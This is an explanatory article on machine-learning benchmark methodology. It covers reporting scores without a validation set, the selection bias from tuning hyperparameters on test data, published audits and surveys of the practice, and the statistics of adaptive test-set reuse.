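# Benchmark Results Reported Without a Validation Set: Fixed Hyperparameters, Tuning on Test Data and Comparability

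## How a score can be reported without a validation set

Machine learning produces programs that learn a task from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. In supervised learning, the most common form, each example pairs an input with its correct answer, called the label, such as a photograph with "dog" or a film review with "positive". Training adjusts the numbers inside a model, its parameters, until the model's answers come close to the labels. Because a model can also do well on its training examples by memorising them, researchers keep a second set of labelled examples, the test set, out of training and report the percentage that the finished model gets right.

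A benchmark compares models publicly. According to *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, the recipe is to split the data into training and test sets, allow anything on the training set, and rank the competing models on the test set. The resulting list, with the best score first, is called a leaderboard. One example is the leaderboard for MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) puts the accuracy of current methods on MNIST at about 99.87%. The same paper describes a field in which a new method is justified largely by beating the best score so far.

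### Settings that training does not learn

Hyperparameters are settings that a researcher chooses before training. They include the learning rate, which sets how far the parameters move at each correction, as well as the size of the network and the number of epochs (full passes through the training data). Raschka (2018), in *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning*, distinguishes hyperparameters from the parameters that the algorithm fits to the data, and notes that choosing them takes an extra procedure around training. A configuration is one complete choice of hyperparameter values, and the tuning budget, written K, is the number of configurations a researcher tries before reporting one.

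A model's score also depends partly on chance. Training usually starts from random parameters and takes the examples in random order, both of which are set by a number called the random seed. Scores vary somewhat with the seed and the division of the data, and this is called run-to-run variation. A model also changes as it trains, so researchers save copies, called checkpoints, and must choose which one to report. This choice, called checkpoint selection, can affect the score. *Measurement-Triggered Channel Memories for Irregularly Sampled Clinical and Wearable Time Series* (2026) used the earliest epoch with the best accuracy on 533 held-out records. Choosing by a different measure on the same records lowered the test score from 98.1% to 97.0% on one division of the data and left it at 97.9% on another. The paper's results table gives only the scores under the rule registered beforehand.

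Researchers normally choose between models by scoring them on a third set of labelled examples, separate from the training and test sets, called the validation or development set. *Machine Learning* (2025), a lecture note, explains that the winner's validation score cannot serve as the published result, because the choice maximised that score. Every measured score reflects both how good the model is and some luck in which examples landed in the set, so the highest of several scores is likely to be partly luck. The expected amount by which it exceeds the model's true performance is the selection bias. A score on a test set that played no part in the choice does not have this bias.

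Test-only evaluation means reporting a test score without having a validation set. Researchers who do this either fix the hyperparameters in advance or choose them by looking at the test scores, and these two practices have quite different effects.

### Four routes to a test score

Take an invented case. Method A is an established way of classifying bird photographs and Method B is a new one. Each needs a learning rate, and the candidates are 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. There are 1,000 validation photographs and 1,000 test photographs. Training both methods at all three rates gives six models, with these accuracies in per cent:

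| Learning rate | A, validation | A, test | B, validation | B, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 81.9 | 81.6 | 81.2 | 80.9 |
| 0.01 | 83.0 | 82.1 | 82.6 | 83.4 |
| 0.001 | 82.4 | 82.9 | 83.1 | 82.4 |

A careful researcher uses the validation columns to pick each method's learning rate, 0.01 for A and 0.001 for B, and reports the test scores of those two models. A second researcher has no validation columns and reports each method's best test score. A third trains both methods at 0.1 because an older paper did, and tries no other rate. A fourth tunes B on the test set and takes A's score from the paper that introduced A, where A was tuned on validation data.

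| Where the numbers came from | Method A | Method B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both validation-tuned | 82.1 | 82.4 | B by 0.3 |
| Both test-tuned | 82.9 | 83.4 | B by 0.5 |
| Both fixed in advance at 0.1 | 81.6 | 80.9 | A by 0.7 |
| A copied from its paper, B test-tuned | 82.1 | 83.4 | B by 1.3 |

Readers of the published paper see only the two middle columns, under a heading such as "Test accuracy (%)", and each pair of numbers looks equally credible.

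All four routes appear in published papers. *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026) is validation-tuned: it sets aside 20% of the labelled training examples in each class, uses only those to choose hyperparameters and checkpoints, and reports the test score of the selected model. The paper describes this as a key change from earlier drafts. Holding out data leaves less for training, so researchers usually retrain on the full training set afterwards. *Forget Me Not* (2025) did this on two image datasets, holding out 10% of the training data for tuning. The results were almost identical to those in its main table, so the lack of a separate validation set had made little difference, at least for that method.

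A well-known case of tuning on test data comes from graph neural networks, which process networks of linked points such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. In *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018) used ten-fold cross-validation. They cut each dataset into ten parts and trained ten times, each time scoring the model on the part left out. They tuned the layer size, the batch size (how many examples are used for each update) and the dropout rate (the share of the network switched off at random during training). Then they averaged the ten accuracy curves, found the single epoch where the average peaked, and reported the accuracy there. They described these figures as validation accuracies in the text but as test set accuracies in the results table. On their code page, they state that the cross-validation had "no test set".

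A split is a test set only if nobody used it to choose anything, whatever its label. In *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026), the code labels one split "test", but the training procedure uses it to decide when to stop and which checkpoint to keep, so the paper reclassifies it as a validation split.

Raschka's simplest recipe uses only a training set and a test set, so hyperparameters have to be fixed in advance, based on intuition or a software library's defaults. This adds no selection bias, provided that the values predate any result on the benchmark. Avoiding selection on the reported data does not by itself meet this condition. *Learning When to Withdraw* (2026), a study of language-model agents, used the final checkpoint and made no selection on the splits it reports. It still warns that these splits are not an untouched final test, because its training curriculum and measuring instrument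 were developed alongside earlier rounds of evaluation.

Copying published scores is often the easiest way to fill a results table. Xu and colleagues tuned and ran one older method themselves, from before the neural networks, but for the competing deep-learning systems they reprinted the accuracies from the original papers. A copied score depends on the procedure used in the original paper, which the new table rarely records. Researchers also copy procedures. *Strategies for Pre-training Graph Neural Networks* (2019) adopted exactly the protocol of Xu and colleagues "for fair comparison", and *Graph Classification via Reference Distribution Learning* (2024) described ten-fold cross-validation with the best average accuracy as typical of the field. Researchers have an incentive to follow this practice, because tuning on validation data puts them at a disadvantage against scores tuned on test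 data.

### Why validation sets go missing

Sometimes a score is reported without a validation set because the benchmark hides its test labels to prevent tuning on test data. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the rules of an annual competition based on ImageNet, a collection of photographs used in computer vision. Entrants received 1,281,167 training images and 50,000 validation images with labels, plus 100,000 test images without labels, and submitted their predictions to a server. The organisers have kept the test labels hidden for every edition after 2010, and *Eval Factsheets* (2025) still lists them as withheld. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) similarly has users upload predictions for nine English-language tasks to a website, which scores each task and ranks systems by their average score.

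When test scores are available only through a server, comparing many variants quickly is inconvenient, so researchers use the labelled public development split as the test set. *EmbBERT* (2025), on language models for very small devices, does this openly with GLUE and cites earlier work that did the same. For ImageNet, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) point out in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* that the official example code of PyTorch, a widely used programming library, scores the model on the validation images after every epoch and keeps the best checkpoint. They also note that other published code prints the word "test" beside validation scores.

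Tuning on the development set is ordinary validation as long as the reported score is computed on the hidden test labels. If the paper reports the development score instead, this becomes tuning on test data. Researchers can always avoid this, even when the test labels are hidden, by holding out part of the training data as a new validation set. On ImageNet, 50,000 images would be about 4% of the training data.

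Small datasets are a better reason for going without a validation set. MUTAG, a standard collection in graph learning, has 188 molecules, so a tenth of it is 18 or 19, and one mistake moves the score on that tenth by 5.3 points, according to *Scaling up graph homomorphism for classification via sampling* (2021). Xu and colleagues gave this as their reason, saying that choosing hyperparameters on 18 molecules would be "extremely unstable", which is a fair concern. Their averaged curve uses all 188 molecules to choose the epoch, but the reported score comes from the same 188 molecules and is still noisy. When the pre-training study followed their protocol, all the accuracies, including those of earlier methods, lay within one standard deviation of each other.

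Other papers set aside validation data from the same datasets. *GraphiT* (2021) kept the outer divisions of Xu and colleagues and took a validation set from each training portion. It selected models by their average validation score over the last 50 epochs, retrained them on the training and validation data together, and reported the average test score over the last 50 epochs, so that a single lucky epoch could not decide the result. *On Inductive Biases for Machine Learning in Data Constrained Settings* (2023) repeats the outer and inner divisions. The 2024 graph paper held out a test set for its larger datasets but used the older protocol for MUTAG and another small dataset, where the test sets would have had 18 and 34 graphs.

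Medical imaging datasets can also be too small to spare many images for validation. DRIVE, a set of retinal photographs, has 20 official training images and 20 test images. *MS-DKC* (2026) still uses a validation set, arguing that choosing a threshold on the official test images would overstate the final performance.

Some benchmarks deliberately use test data that differ from the training data. Wang and colleagues built GLUE to reward knowledge that carries over from one task to another, and for some of its tasks the training data do not match the genre of the test set. In one of these, a pronoun puzzle with 634 training examples and 146 test examples, development scores are misleading because the development set shares sentences with the training set but gives them different labels. A model that has memorised its training examples therefore gets the matching development examples wrong.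 *GeNeX* (2026) argues more generally that a small or unrepresentative validation set encourages overfitting to that set, which leads to choices that suit its examples and little else.

When validation scores don't match test scores, some researchers select models on the test set. *Leveraging Model Soups to Classify Intangible Cultural Heritage Images* (2026) classifies photographs from the Mekong Delta. Its validation scores were well above its test scores, by up to four points of accuracy. The researchers therefore saved 24 checkpoints that did well on validation data, scored all of them on the test set, and reported the one with the best test result. They used only validation data to build their main proposal, a "soup" that averages the parameters of several checkpoints, so the comparison favours the plain models over the soups. The paper discloses this procedure in an appendix, but the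 results table does not show it.

The last reason is the expense of extra training runs. In the bird example, a final retraining on all the data would add two runs to the six, and ten-fold cross-validation would turn the six into sixty. For a large model, a single run may already strain the budget. Fregonara and colleagues suspect that much test tuning in work on large models happens because training has become so expensive that researchers assume test-tuned scores can fairly be compared with each other. They offer this as a hypothesis, and nobody has asked the researchers concerned.

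### Whether the score is too high, and whether the order is right

That assumption shows why two questions need separate answers. The first is whether the level of a score would hold on new data of the same kind, which a clinic needs to know when deciding whether to rely on a classifier. The second is whether the better method ranks higher, which is mostly what a researcher needs to know when deciding which method to build on.

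Raschka gives an example in which a flawed evaluation procedure still ranks models correctly. If three models have accuracies of 75%, 70% and 65%, and the procedure takes ten percentage points off each, the resulting figures of 65%, 60% and 55% are all wrong but their order is still right. He concludes that a biased estimate is acceptable for choosing between models if the bias affects all of them equally. According to the Max Planck Institute essay, something similar holds across whole benchmarks, where model rankings carry over from one dataset to another to a surprising degree but absolute accuracies do not.

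The comparison then depends on both methods being tuned equally on the test set. Fregonara and colleagues write a measured accuracy as the sum of a configuration's accuracy on the full population of data and a bias from chance features of the particular sample. When both methods are tuned on the same test set, both can exploit its chance features, and the two gains may roughly cancel. When only one method is tuned this way, its gain is not offset. In the bird example, test tuning raises A's accuracy by 0.8 points and B's by 1.0, so both results are too high but B still leads. If a test-tuned A (82.9) is compared with a validation-tuned B (82.4), however, A leads.

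Fixing the learning rate in advance at 0.1 gives the opposite pattern. Neither score has selection bias, because no selection took place, and each is a fair estimate of the method's performance at that rate. Yet A comes out ahead, because at 0.1 it scores 0.5 points below its validation-tuned score, while B scores 1.5 points below its own.

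## How often papers and code choose settings on the test set

Researchers have tried to measure how common test tuning is by counting scores in papers, asking authors and searching code. None of these methods involves watching someone choose a learning rate, so the figures describe practices that are close to test tuning to varying degrees.

### Counting the models scored on test data

Van der Goot (2021), in *We Need to Talk About train-dev-test Splits*, counted the new models scored on test data in each of 100 random papers from the 2010 and 2020 proceedings of ACL, a leading natural language processing conference. The count was below four in half of the 2010 papers but only a quarter of the 2020 papers.

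The proposed explanation is that neural networks changed how researchers use the development set. Before them, a researcher with a new method would try all its versions on the development set and take only the best one to the test set, to compare it with an existing method. Neural networks train for many epochs and begin to memorise their training examples, so researchers now use the development set for checkpoint selection, scoring the model on it after every epoch and keeping the best checkpoint. They often also stop training once the score stops rising (early stopping). Researchers tune the learning rate once, but they select a checkpoint in every run, so each version's development score is already the best of perhaps twenty and too high for a fair comparison between versions. Researchers who notice the problem compare versions on the test set instead.

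Van der Goot worries that the more models each paper scores on a test set, the sooner the set stops giving a fair test. Suppose a test set can support N evaluations before researchers' design choices start to fit its quirks. The number of papers that can use it fairly is then N divided by the average number of models per paper. If N were 1,000, the set would serve 250 papers that scored four models each, but only 100 that scored ten. Nobody knows the real value of N, but the argument holds as long as it is finite.

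The count is rough. One annotator did all of it, ignoring repeated runs with different seeds, older methods included for comparison, and anything in an appendix. A figure with more than ten versions of a model counted as ten. The count excludes fifteen papers from 2010 and five from 2020 because they presented no new model or only analysed existing ones. Papers from 2010 also more often used datasets made for a single study, where repeated testing does less harm.

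More importantly, the number of models scored on test data doesn't measure how many choices researchers made there. A paper may print test scores for six versions after its researchers chose the main one on development data, and a researcher who tried forty configurations on the test set and printed only the best adds just one to the count. The rise from 2010 to 2020 therefore shows that researchers had more opportunity to choose on test data, and it fits the early-stopping explanation, but it doesn't show how many did so.

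### Asking authors how they tune

*Survey of machine-learning experimental methods at NeurIPS2019 and ICLR2020*, by Bouthillier and Varoquaux, reports how researchers with papers at two of the main machine-learning conferences said they ran their experiments. According to Varoquaux, 35.6% of the NeurIPS authors and 48.6% of the ICLR authors replied. Among respondents' papers with experiments, the vast majority had tuned their hyperparameters rather than fixing them all in advance.

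Almost half of those who tuned did it by hand. Most of the others used grid search, which tries every combination from a short list of values. *Bayesian Optimization is Superior to Random Search for Machine Learning Hyperparameter Tuning* reports from the same survey that only 7% of the NeurIPS papers and 6% of the ICLR papers used anything else, such as methods that pick the next configuration based on earlier results. Authors typically tuned three to five hyperparameters and trained fewer than 50 models to tune them.

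This is the best available evidence on the tuning budget K, and it suggests that K is usually small. That estimate is uncertain because people who tune by hand may not record what they tried. Authors also reported only about four results per model and task, which gives readers little basis for judging run-to-run variation.

Most respondents said that they had also tuned the older methods in their comparisons, typically about four of them. This is more reassuring than reprinting scores from other papers, though the answers are self-reported and more than half of those asked did not reply. The survey gives a fair idea of how much tuning researchers do, but Varoquaux's summary doesn't separate tuning on validation data from tuning on test data.

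### What published code shows

Code can reveal steps that a paper leaves out. Besides the PyTorch example, Fregonara and colleagues list three well-known image models, DeiT, BEiT and MAE, whose code labels the ImageNet validation images as the "test" set in printed messages and measurement names. They also list two works that present their hyperparameter search as an ablation (a study of how much each ingredient contributes) on those same images.

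Their language examples are Google's BERT, released in 2018, and Facebook's 2019 successor, RoBERTa. For the GLUE tasks, BERT's developers search exhaustively over settings and keep the model with the best score on the development set. On the smaller tasks, they also train several times from different random starting points and select the best result on the development set. RoBERTa's developers keep only the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy and report its score on the same validation set.

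These examples are not equally strong. The RoBERTa example is complete, because the same labels were used to choose settings and to compute the reported score. The text Fregonara and colleagues quote for BERT shows only the choice of settings, which is ordinary validation for any score that GLUE's server later computes on hidden labels. The word "test" in the DeiT, BEiT and MAE code shows where the scores come from, but not whether anyone adjusted a learning rate after seeing them. Anyone who quotes the best accuracy from the PyTorch example is reporting a test-tuned score, even if they tuned only the epoch.

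Fregonara and colleagues picked these cases to show that the practice exists among influential models, and the cases do show this. But because they were hand-picked, they can't be used to estimate how common the practice is.

Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues (2022) did a much larger search, of ordinary code, for *Data Leakage in Notebooks*. They wrote a program that looks for data leakage, meaning any route by which test data influence training, and ran it on 107,603 notebooks (documents that combine code with its results) from GitHub projects created in September 2021. The program traces each dataset from loading to scoring. It treats data that a notebook uses for scoring more than once as validation data, and reports "multi-test leakage" if this leaves no model in the notebook with independent test data.

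| Notebooks | Number | Flagged for multi-test leakage |
|---|---|---|
| All from GitHub | 107,603 | 18.5% |
| From projects with at least ten stars (users' marks of approval) | 920 | 15.9% |
| Tutorials | 1,157 | 11.3% |
| Course assignments | 7,576 | 22.0% |

The overall figure is probably too low, because the program misses some leakage. When Yang and colleagues checked 100 random notebooks by hand, they found multi-test leakage in 32. The program could process 94 of the 100 and reported multi-test leakage in 19. Across all types of leakage, 40 of its 41 warnings were correct, but it missed 19 of 59 problems. Leakage is also hard to find by hand. A second look changed the labels of seven notebooks, and in flagged notebooks the places that score models on the same data are 255 lines apart on average.

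Multi-test leakage also covers more than test tuning. In the bird example, the researcher who trained both methods at a learning rate of 0.1 and scored both on the same test photographs would trigger the warning, although she chose nothing by test score. The program also cannot detect a test set reused across several notebooks or in earlier versions of one. Yang and colleagues point out that independent test data may exist outside the notebook. Most of the code is not research, so the figures are better evidence about habits in the wider community than about published results tables.

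### Audits of published research

The closest thing to a direct count of papers with settings chosen on the test set comes from computer security, where researchers train models to recognise malicious software or network attacks. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) checked 30 papers from the field's four top conferences for ten common mistakes. One mistake was "biased parameter selection", where a method's final settings depend on the test set, for instance because the researchers used it to tune hyperparameters or set a detection threshold.

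Two reviewers independently read each paper, along with its appendices and any code or data, and then discussed it with a third reviewer present. If they could not agree on how serious a problem was, they recorded the milder verdict. *Pitfalls in Machine Learning for Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2024), the later version of the study, reports biased parameter selection in three of the 30 papers (10%). Counting partial cases, each of the ten mistakes affected at least 17% of the papers.

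Three papers out of 30 is a weak basis for estimating a rate, and the categories overlap. Arp and colleagues found "data snooping" at least partly present in 73% of the papers. That category includes using the test set to choose parameters or learning algorithms before the final evaluation, but it also includes unrelated errors, such as training on data from after the period being tested. The 73% may therefore include some papers that tuned on the test set, but most of it may be unrelated to tuning.

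Arp and colleagues also contacted 135 of the papers' authors. Of the 49 who replied, 62% thought this kind of parameter selection was easy to avoid. If they are right, cost and small datasets explain less of the problem in security than in fields where researchers give them as reasons.

Surveys of leakage in other sciences report larger totals, but they are less relevant to how often papers choose settings on the test set. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected 22 earlier reviews from 17 fields, which together had found errors in 294 papers. By May 2024 their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had reached 41 reviews, 30 fields and 648 papers. It includes a review of clinical epidemiology that found problems in 48 of 71 papers and one of genomics that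 found problems in 23 of 41. In both cases, researchers had used test data to help choose input variables.

None of the eight types of leakage that Kapoor and Narayanan define is hyperparameter tuning on the test set, though one, choosing input variables on the test set, is similar. Their "no test set" type means scoring a model on the examples it trained on, which is a far more serious error than test-only evaluation. Their totals can also easily mislead. They list 22 of 30 security papers as affected, which matches the 73% for data snooping, but only three of those papers had biased parameter selection. Kapoor and Narayanan cover only science that uses machine learning as a tool, not research on the methods themselves, where most of the leaderboards are.

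They call their total a lower bound because most of the reviews examined only the text of papers, not the code. They did not assemble a representative sample, so dividing the number of affected papers by the number reviewed would not give a rate for science as a whole.

For research on methods, most of the evidence covers one field at a time. In metric learning, which trains models to place similar items close together, researchers who re-ran published methods found that most of the original papers had no validation set. A 2026 audit by Koleiev and colleagues examined the leading submissions to the ADMET benchmark, a set of 22 public tasks on how drugs behave in the body that is part of the Therapeutics Data Commons. According to *Calibrated Uncertainty Quantification on TDC ADMET* (2026), the audit found reproducibility failures, data leakage and model choices influenced by the public test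 sets. Chemistry World's *Benchmark flaws may be distorting AI drug-discovery leaderboards* reports that a different audit, of 51 datasets, found conflicting labels and overlap between training and test data. Those flaws can also change which method appears best, but they come from the data and would remain even if everyone tuned properly.

Outsiders usually cannot see this choice for commercial language models. A company may score many versions of its model and publish only the best. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) therefore assumes a number of candidates and tests whether a published lead would remain statistically significant after correcting for that number. One lead that was significant without correction lost significance under every correction once the assumed number reached three. This tests how fragile the claims are, but it cannot establish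 how many versions any company tried.

### Why a silent paper settles nothing

Many papers don't explain how their settings were chosen. A learning rate of 0.01 given without explanation may come from earlier work, or from tuning on validation data or on the test set. Van der Goot found that many papers, especially from 2020, did not even state which split their results came from. The annotator could usually work out the split by comparing results within the paper or looking at the code, but knowing the split does not show how the settings were chosen.

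Arp and colleagues marked a paper "unclear from text" when it described neither its hyperparameters nor its tuning. In a sample of 30, each unclear paper raises the rate of test-set tuning by more than three percentage points if an audit counts it as test-tuned rather than sound.

Reading more carefully does not always help. Kapoor and Narayanan re-ran studies that used machine learning to predict civil wars and found leakage in all four that compared complex models with an older statistical method. They say that reading the papers could not have revealed any of these errors. Code helps more, but published code usually includes the final settings and not the discarded ones, so a learning rate chosen on test data looks the same as one chosen any other way.

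## What theory predicts when the test set is used to choose

Papers and code seldom show how a researcher chose the settings, but the size of the test set and the number of configurations scored on it are enough to estimate how much selection raises the winning score.

### One model, fixed in advance

Suppose a researcher fixes the hyperparameters in advance, trains one model and scores it on n test examples drawn at random from the kind of data the model is meant for. The model's true accuracy, p, is the share of all such data it gets right. Each test example therefore has probability p of being answered correctly, so the model gets np of the n examples right on average. Its score can be above or below p on any one test set, but it is an unbiased estimate of p, meaning that it equals p on average.

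The number of correct answers has a variance of np(1 − p). Dividing by n and taking the square root gives the typical size of the error in the score, its standard error:

σ = √(p(1 − p) / n)

With a true accuracy of 80% and 1,000 test examples, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000) = 0.0126, or 1.26 percentage points. Raschka gives the usual 95% confidence interval as 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, here about 2.5 points. Even if the test set was not used to make any choices, a score of 80% on 1,000 examples is therefore consistent with a true accuracy from about 77.5% to 82.5%. Halving that range would take four times as many examples.

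All of this assumes that the model is independent of the test examples. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) point out in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that this is often false because researchers rarely use a test set only once. Testing many models and reporting only the best is one well-known way to violate the assumption.

### The best of K scores

In the smallest case, a researcher scores two configurations, both with true accuracy p, and reports the higher score. The larger of any two numbers equals their average plus half the distance between them. The average of two unbiased scores is itself unbiased, so the reported score exceeds p on average by half the expected distance between the two. This selection bias is positive unless the two scores always agree. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the bias is 0.56σ, or 0.7 points in the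 example.

For larger K, let m(K) be the average of the highest of K independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It has no simple formula, but it can be computed numerically or looked up in statistical tables. The expected bias is σ × m(K). With 30 equally good configurations and independent errors, m(30) is 2.04 and the expected bias is 1.26 × 2.04, or about 2.6 points, so a method whose true accuracy is 80% would be reported at about 82.6% on average.

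A common approximation replaces m(K) with √(2 ln K), where ln is the natural logarithm. This is really an upper limit, and the proof is short:

1. Let M be the largest of the K errors and t any positive number. Then exp(tM) cannot exceed the sum of exp(t × error) over all K configurations, because exp(tM) is one of the terms in that sum.
2. For a normal error with standard deviation σ, each term averages exp(t²σ²/2). The average of exp(tM) is therefore at most K × exp(t²σ²/2).
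3. The exponential function curves upwards, so exp(t × average of M) is no larger than the average of exp(tM).
4. Taking logarithms and dividing by t, the average of M is at most (ln K)/t + tσ²/2. The best choice of t is √(2 ln K)/σ, which gives σ√(2 ln K).

The derivation does not assume that the errors are independent, so the limit also holds when they are dependent. At K = 30 the limit is 3.3 points, about a quarter more than the exact figure. The table extends the example to other tuning budgets, and its last column covers correlated errors, which come next in the argument.

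| Configurations tried (K) | m(K) | √(2 ln K) | Bias, independent errors | Bias, errors correlated at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.48 | 1.1 points | 0.5 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 | 1.9 points | 0.9 points |
| 30 | 2.04 | 2.61 | 2.6 points | 1.2 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 | 3.2 points | 1.4 points |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 | 4.1 points | 1.8 points |

The bias grows quickly over the first few configurations and then very slowly, so a reader who knows K only roughly can still judge its effect. Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Winning by Peeking*, apply the formula to their own software, which searches automatically for a good model within a time limit and originally scored every candidate on the test set. They note that √(2 ln K) rises only from 2.45 to 2.86 as K goes from 20 to 60. They also point out that a longer time limit allows more candidates, so software with this flaw appears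 to make better use of extra computing time than it does.

Checkpoint selection also adds to K. A researcher who trains 30 configurations for 20 epochs each and reports the best epoch of the best run is choosing among 600 scores. If all 600 were equally distinct, m(K) would rise from 2.04 to about 3.1. The true increase is smaller, because neighbouring epochs of one run produce very similar models.

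Statisticians have described the same effect in other settings. *Comparison of Bayesian predictive methods for model selection* (2015) calls it selection-induced bias. According to *Understanding predictive information criteria for Bayesian models* (2013), the bias is small when the comparison covers few models, but selection can overfit strongly when there are very many. Economists call the effect the winner's curse, and *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds* (2026) uses that term to explain why the study chose its models on one part of the data and evaluated them on another.

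Assuming that all configurations are equally good gives a pessimistic estimate of selection bias. For two configurations with independent errors of 1.26 points, the bias is 0.7 points if they are equally good and 0.4 if one is truly better by two points. If one is better by five points, the bias is about 0.01, because the better one wins almost every time. A search over wildly different learning rates, most of which fail, therefore produces less bias than this assumption predicts for its K, since only the few configurations near the top contribute much bias.

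### Why errors on shared test items cancel

In practice, researchers score all K configurations on the same examples instead of drawing a fresh test set for each, so the errors are not independent. If the 1,000 test photographs include unusually many blurred ones, all 30 models score lower, and if they include many easy ones, all 30 score higher. These shared shifts cannot help one configuration beat another.

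A model's score can therefore be written as

score of configuration k = p + c + d(k)

where c is the luck common to all the models and d(k) is the part specific to configuration k. If the errors of any two configurations have a correlation of r, the variance of c is rσ² and the variance of d(k) is (1 − r)σ². The highest score is then p + c plus the highest of the d values. Over many possible test sets c averages zero, so the expected bias is

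σ × √(1 − r) × m(K)

With r = 0.8, √(1 − r) is 0.45, and the bias for 30 configurations falls from 2.6 points to about 1.2.

Only the bias shrinks, however. The reported number still includes the common luck c, which has a standard deviation of about 1.1 points in this example. A test-tuned score of 81.2% would be too high by 1.2 points on average and, like any score on 1,000 examples, would also be uncertain by roughly as much in either direction.

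The correlation depends on how often the models make the same mistakes. For two models with 80% accuracy, r = 0.8 means that they are both right or both wrong on 93.6% of the examples, compared with 68% if their errors were independent. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, measured this agreement for 66 well-known ImageNet models and found an average of 85%, where independent errors would give 62%. These figures imply a correlation of about 0.6, which would put the bias in the example at 1.6 points. The 66 models have quite different designs, so configurations of a single method probably agree more closely. Mania and colleagues also found high agreement throughout a large random search over hyperparameters on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs.

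Zhang and Zhao make the same argument about shared test rows, so they use σ√(2 ln K), with σ calculated from test accuracy and test set size, only as a rough screen. A lead smaller than this figure could be due to selection. Their own measurements were about a fifth of that.

The size of the test set affects the bias more than the tuning budget does. With 80% accuracy, 30 configurations and r = 0.8, the bias is about 2.7 points on 188 examples, the number of molecules in MUTAG. It is about 0.4 points on 10,000 examples and less than 0.2 on 50,000, the size of ImageNet's validation set. Tuning on test data can therefore badly distort a table of graph-learning results while having little effect on ImageNet results.

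Variation between training runs raises the best score further. Suppose it gives the models' true accuracies a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The best of 30 scores in the example then exceeds 80% by about 1.5 points. Roughly 0.7 of this is a real advantage that the chosen model would keep on new data. The remaining 0.9 comes from the test sample and would vanish on new examples. Another researcher who retrains the method with a new seed gets neither part.

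### When the ranking survives

Let A and B be two methods, with bias(A) and bias(B) for what each gains from selection. If their researchers used the same test set, the common luck c drops out of the comparison, and the expected gap between the two reported scores is

true gap + bias(A) − bias(B)

If both researchers tuned on the test set with K = 30, both scores are about 1.2 points too high, so the biases cancel in the comparison and the better method still leads on average.

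Taking the maximum even makes the comparison slightly more stable. From one test set to another, the best of 30 scores varies only about half as much as the part of a single model's score that is specific to that model. When all the configurations are about equally good, a small true lead is therefore more likely to show up if both scores were tuned on the test set than if both were tuned on a validation set.

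The biases are equal only under certain conditions, the most obvious being an equal tuning budget. If researchers try three configurations of one method and 100 of another, the biases are about 0.5 and 1.4 points, so two equally good methods show a gap of about 0.9 points in favour of the one with the larger budget. Unequal budgets are common because a team developing a new method has strong reasons to try many versions of it and few reasons to do the same for an older competitor.

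The bias also depends on how much a method's configurations disagree. Suppose both researchers try 30 configurations, but A's have a correlation of 0.8 and B's only 0.5, perhaps because training is less stable. B's bias is then about 1.8 points and A's 1.2, which gives B a false lead of more than half a point. Trying the same number of configurations is therefore not enough to make a comparison fair.

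Comparing a validation-tuned model with a test-tuned one is worse than either difference alone. If the two models are equally good and the test-tuned one had K = 30, the validation-tuned model trails by the full 1.2 points. In the bird example, where K was 3, both gains from test tuning fall between the 0.5 and 1.1 points in the table's first row, so the example's invented numbers are realistic in size.

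Fregonara and colleagues also state that choosing a method's configuration by validation score or by test score gives the same winner if the true difference between two configurations is larger than the difference in luck between them on both datasets. Test tuning then changes nothing in the table. Otherwise, luck decides the choice in either procedure. If the validation and test sets are the same size, neither procedure picks truly better configurations than the other on average, and only the reported score differs.

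These predictions are about averages. On a single benchmark, a worse method can lead by chance even when both methods are tuned the same way. If A is truly 0.2 points better than B, 1,000 test examples are too few to show this reliably, however the methods are tuned.

### When each try depends on earlier scores

So far K has counted configurations that the researcher could have listed before seeing any score, as in a grid search or a random search. Many researchers instead look at the last result and decide what to try next, and almost half of the surveyed authors who tuned their models did it by hand. Choosing configurations based on earlier results is called adaptive reuse, and it weakens what statisticians can guarantee.

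*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) gives the standard guarantee for a fixed list of K configurations scored on n test examples: the probability that any score is wrong by more than ε is at most 2K × exp(−2ε²n). With 1,000 examples and 30 configurations, all 30 scores are within 6.0 points of the truth with at least 95% probability. With 3,000 configurations, the margin rises only to 7.6 points, because it depends on K through its logarithm. Using a sharper calculation, Mania and colleagues find that a researcher could score 257,397 fixed models with a true accuracy of 75.6% on 50,000 images and still have all the scores within one point of the truth, with 95% probability. Allowing for the similarity of real models increases that number of models about fourfold.

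When each choice depends on earlier scores, the guarantee has to cover every model the researcher might have trained, including those that other scores would have led to. The first score can take n + 1 values, from none correct to all correct, and each might lead to a different second model. Two scores have (n + 1)² possible combinations. Mania and colleagues put the total for K rounds at up to (n + 1)^(K − 1) models. Replacing K with that number in the standard guarantee gives an error of up to 32 points for 30 configurations and 1,000 examples, which is too large for the guarantee to be useful in practice. Apart from a logarithmic factor, the possible error grows like √(K/n), compared with √(ln K / n) for a fixed list.

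Such a large figure might only mean that the proof is too cautious. Blum and Hardt show otherwise with an attack that works on any two-class task whose scores are public, such as a competition leaderboard. The attacker never looks at the data:

1. Fill in K answer sheets at random.
2. Submit each sheet and note its score.
3. Throw away the sheets that got more than half of the answers wrong.
4. For each test item, take the majority vote of the remaining sheets, and submit the result.

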